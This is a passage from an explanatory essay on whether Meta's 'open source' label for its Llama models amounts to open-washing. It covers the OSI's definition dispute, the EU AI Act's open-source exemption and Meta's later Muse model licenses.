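The OSI has said since the launch that it would keep revising the definition. In the 2025 report, it announced an online conference on data governance for that October and asked for examples from fields such as biotechnology and computer vision, because language models had dominated the debate. That same month, OSI speakers were due to present recommendations to its board for an updated version, according to the program for All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025).

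Kühn stood for the OSI's board on a promise to repeal the Open Source AI Definition and reissue it as recommendations. A group called the Open Source Alliance published a competing Open Weight Definition, as FOSS Force reported.

Meanwhile, more developers have adopted standard licenses. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (August 2026) notes that half of the ten most-used open-weight models had OSI-approved licenses, but that this does not mean they meet the OSAID. Unlike with Llama, whether those models meet it depends on the requirements for code and data, so revising those requirements would matter much more for them.

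The OSI scheduled small meetings to revisit the definition's future in Raleigh, North Carolina, on October 21, 2026, and in Barcelona on October 27 (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source AI Salons*, 2026). Participants from industry, government, universities and civil society were to discuss how the OSAID works in practice and where they disagree. The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. By contrast, the working groups in 2024 voted under their initials in a public spreadsheet, which allowed Sam to recount the votes.

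## Judging whether Meta's label is open-washing

Open-washing means presenting something as open when it is not, to gain the credit that openness brings. The word is a variation on "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. A critic who calls a company's label open-washing has to show that the label misleads people and that the company benefits from it, not just that the product fails a definition of open source. A student who calls a hobby project "open source" but gives it a noncommercial license, for example, has probably just misunderstood the term.

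In its second statement on Llama, the Open Source Initiative accused Meta of "falsely promoting" the models and trying to redefine open source "for their own benefit". It listed the criteria that the license fails but did not explain how Meta would benefit.

### Meta's defense

Meta made its fullest case for the label in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He compared Llama to Linux. Large technology companies once developed their own closed versions of the Unix operating system, and Linux overtook them because anyone could modify it and it cost less. Zuckerberg expected open AI models to overtake closed ones in the same way. With Llama, developers could fine-tune a model on their own data, run it anywhere, keep sensitive information off another company's servers, and avoid depending on a supplier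 that might change its model or its terms. He also argued that wide scrutiny would make open models safer than closed ones.

Most of these advantages are real, and they come from having the weights. A hospital that runs Llama on its own machines can keep patient records in the building, whatever anyone calls the license. But independence from a supplier depends on the license terms. A developer who wants the next version of Llama has to accept whatever license Meta has written for it, and a company over the 700-million-user limit has to ask Meta for permission. The comparison with Linux fails here, because Meta runs its data centers on Linux and has never needed permission from Linux's developers, however many users it had.

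Meta's other defense was its reply to the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) reports that a spokesperson told The Verge that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions don't cover the complexities of today's fast-changing models. The spokesperson added that Meta would keep working with the OSI and other industry groups. SiliconANGLE described Meta's response as agreeing to disagree, since Meta also said it agreed with the OSI on many things.

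This is a fair answer to the OSAID, which was at most a day old and which many open source developers also disliked, but it doesn't answer the objection to the license. AI complicates the questions of which parts of a model count as its source code and whether a developer must publish the training data, but the 700-million-user clause involves neither. A spreadsheet program with the same clause would fail the Open Source Definition (OSD) for the same reason Llama does.

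Zuckerberg's comparison of Llama with Linux works only if readers assume the established meaning of "open source." Meta therefore can't easily rely on that meaning to promote its models and then, when someone checks the license, argue that the term has no fixed meaning in AI because no accepted definition covers it. If the term had no fixed meaning, Meta's use of it couldn't be false, but the label would also have given developers no information about Llama.

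### Whether the label misled people

Meta never hid the license. Anyone who downloaded Llama had to accept it, and a company's lawyers could read its user limit. The open-washing complaint is about people who heard Llama called open source and didn't read the license, or who reasonably thought they didn't need to.

The OSI told the Financial Times in October 2024 that Meta was polluting the term "open source" and confusing people about which models are truly open, Mobile World Live reported. The OSI is an interested party, and its second statement gives no example of a developer whom the label misled. Press coverage is better evidence of confusion. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) said the launch came more than a year after Meta released "its last open-source AI model". That model must be Llama 4, whose license excludes large companies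 and most developers in the European Union. A specialist technology outlet was therefore still repeating Meta's description three years after the OSI first objected to it.

It is harder to say whether Meta meant to mislead anyone. In July 2023 its staff might have used "open source" loosely, as many people in AI did. After the OSI asked for a correction that month, Meta knew that the organization responsible for the definition considered the label wrong, but it kept using the label for nearly two more years. Meta may sincerely have believed that the term should be broader, but it still used "open source" in its announcements while its FAQ accurately described the terms as "a bespoke commercial license".

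### What Meta gained

In his essay, Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's own interest. Meta did not want to build its products on a rival's closed models, and he expected that if many other companies used Llama, they would produce tools and improvements that Meta could use too. Giving the models away also cost Meta little, because selling access to them wasn't its business. Thurai, an analyst whom SiliconANGLE quoted, was more critical, saying that Meta was only after attention, more users and "free testing and validation". Thurai doubted that Meta would ever release a model that met the OSI's definition, since rivals could then use it for free.

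These benefits come mainly from publishing the weights. If Meta had called the same files open-weight, developers would still have downloaded them, found their faults and written software for them. To show open-washing, critics need to show that Meta benefited from the term "open source" itself, and the evidence for that is weaker.

The label may not have done much for adoption. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects about open models, thinks that licenses so far "haven't been the determining factor of AI adoption" (Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). If developers choose models mostly by performance, the label probably doesn't sway many of them. It could matter more to people who never download a model, such as legislators, investors and newspaper readers. The comparison with Linux was useful to Meta with that audience, though the goodwill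 it produced is hard to measure.

### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The most concrete benefit critics have suggested is lighter regulation. The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists* raised the possibility that Meta was exploiting regulatory loopholes while trying to define open source AI on its own terms. The suspected loophole is in the European Union's AI Act, which treats some open source models more leniently.

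In their 2024 paper *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI*, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, assessed more than 45 systems on 14 dimensions of openness, including training data, documentation, licensing and means of access. They found that many systems whose makers called them open source were "open weight" at best, and that many of the makers withheld information about their training data. They warned that if regulators judged openness by a single feature, such as the license, companies could escape scrutiny by meeting that requirement and keeping the rest private.

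The exemption is narrower than it sounds. Under the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model, one that can serve many tasks, must write technical documentation, give it to companies that build on the model, and supply it to the authorities on request. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that those companies need to understand a model's capabilities to integrate it and meet their own obligations. A firm that builds a program for screening job applications, for example, needs to know what the underlying model does badly. A developer whose model qualifies as open source does not have to provide this documentation.

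An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. So even with the exemption, Meta would have had to summarize what it trained Llama on, which is the information the OSAID's supporters most want.

The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. Their developers must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure, even if it is open source, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They must also evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. On that presumption, Meta would have to meet the full set of duties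 for that model under any license.

For smaller models, the license terms decide the matter. The guidelines require a license that permits people to use, modify and redistribute the model. They rule out licenses limited to research or noncommercial use, bans on redistribution, and restrictions based on the number of users. Llama's 700-million-user clause is a restriction of the last kind. The Commission might tolerate some of the bans in Meta's Acceptable Use Policy on safety grounds, but the user limit disqualifies Llama anyway. The developer also must not charge for the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, but Meta reserves the right to charge companies over the limit.

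The guidelines are not legally binding, as CADE also points out, and a court could read the Act differently. But the Commission's AI Office follows them in enforcing the Act, and under them Meta gains nothing by calling Llama open source. Before July 2025 the position was less clear, and a company could have gained by persuading lawmakers to accept its own meaning of the term. That gives Meta a possible motive but doesn't show that it obtained the benefit.

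### Whether the charge is too blunt

One objection to the word "open-washing" is that it suggests a sham, when Meta gave people something valuable. A company that lets customers use its model only through its own servers releases much less than Meta did, but nobody accuses it of open-washing, because it never claimed to be open. The term is also all-or-nothing, like the OSAID, although Liesenfeld and Dingemanse themselves treat openness as a matter of degree.

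Many people who use these models, such as Lambert, also know exactly what is wrong with the licenses. Lambert called Meta's latest open-weight model "extremely not open-source" by the standards of open source software and criticized nearly every term in its license, but in the same article welcomed the release as a large step forward for American open models. Lambert also reports that almost nobody obeys the attribution rule Meta introduced with Llama, and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. For a hobbyist who runs a model at home, the difference between this license and an open source one may be mostly theoretical.

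Llama's license poses a practical risk for a company that has to satisfy its lawyers or investors. Lambert thinks complex, nonstandard licenses are also an unnecessary risk for labs that want people to adopt their models, because the terms could start to matter more. Informed users like Llama, which counts in the model's favor but doesn't justify calling it open source. EleutherAI welcomed Llama 2's license but rejected that label.

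Llama can be better than most of its competitors and still be falsely described. The accusation of open-washing is unfair if it means that Meta only pretended to release anything. It is well founded as a complaint about the label, because Meta kept calling Llama "open source" to win support for its models, though the term implies more rights than the license gave. It remains uncertain how much support came from the term itself rather than from the release of the weights.

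### From Llama to Muse

By July 2025, Zuckerberg had become less enthusiastic about open releases. He wrote in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of advanced AI (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). A year earlier, he had presented openness as the safer course.

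In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model in Muse, the family that followed Llama, and kept its weights private. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described this as a pivot away from the open-weights strategy. Developers could use Muse Spark only through Meta's servers. Meta did not claim the model was open, so there was no open-source label to dispute.

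In August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would resume open releases and asked the US government to reduce regulatory obstacles to them. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta also had commercial reasons, including reassuring investors and regaining momentum after its recent models had fallen short of its rivals'.

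According to the hosting company Baseten, Muse Glimmer has the standard Apache 2.0 license, which the OSI approves. That removes the objection the OSI made to every Llama license it examined. To meet the OSAID, Meta would also have to publish the training code and describe the training data, including the material that Muse Spark generated to train Glimmer.

Meta went back to a license of its own for Muse Spark Open, which it released on October 15, 2026. The model is much larger, with 816 billion parameters, and is based on the August version of Muse Spark. Meta gave it extra safety training because people would run it without the safeguards in Meta's own services. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had meanwhile released a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3, without deciding whether to publish the weights. Constantin also noted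 that models this capable are likely to fall into the AI Act's systemic-risk category, where an open source license brings no exemption.

The new license replaces the limit on users with a limit on revenue, but accounts of the revenue limit differ. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Lambert puts the limit at $20 million a month and counts revenue from the company's entire business. A hosting company with revenue of $36 million a year, or $3 million a month, would need Meta's agreement according to Riley but not Lambert.

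The license fails the OSD on either account. It treats companies differently based on revenue, contrary to criterion 5. It also bars military and critical infrastructure uses, contrary to criterion 6, and if Riley is right that the limit applies only to hosted services, it singles out one line of business too. Products built on the model must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. Lambert adds that the terms extend to the model's output, so developers can't be sure it's safe to train other models on it. Meta has become more generous in one respect. Lambert reads the license as allowing internal research and applications, whereas a company over Llama's user limit can't use Llama for anything until Meta agrees.

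Meta's description has clearly changed. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls the model "open-weight" throughout and admits to "limited commercial terms", which Meta says "allow many developers to use the model for free". It uses "open-source" only once, for Ice Cubes, an app that Meta had the model work on as a test. The OSI had been asking Meta to make this distinction between open-weight and open-source since 2023. The charge of open-washing has little force against this announcement, apart from the word "Open" in the model's name.

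Meta seems to use "open-weight" for any model whose weights people can download, so the new wording shouldn't be read as an admission that Llama's license was restrictive. Meta even applies the term to Muse Glimmer, although it could have claimed more by pointing to that model's Apache license. The announcement doesn't mention the OSI or the old dispute, and Meta may just have adopted the term the rest of the industry now uses. The change does weaken one excuse for the earlier label, that AI is too complex for the existing terms. "Open-weight" would have described Llama accurately too, because its weights were just as downloadable as Muse Spark Open's.
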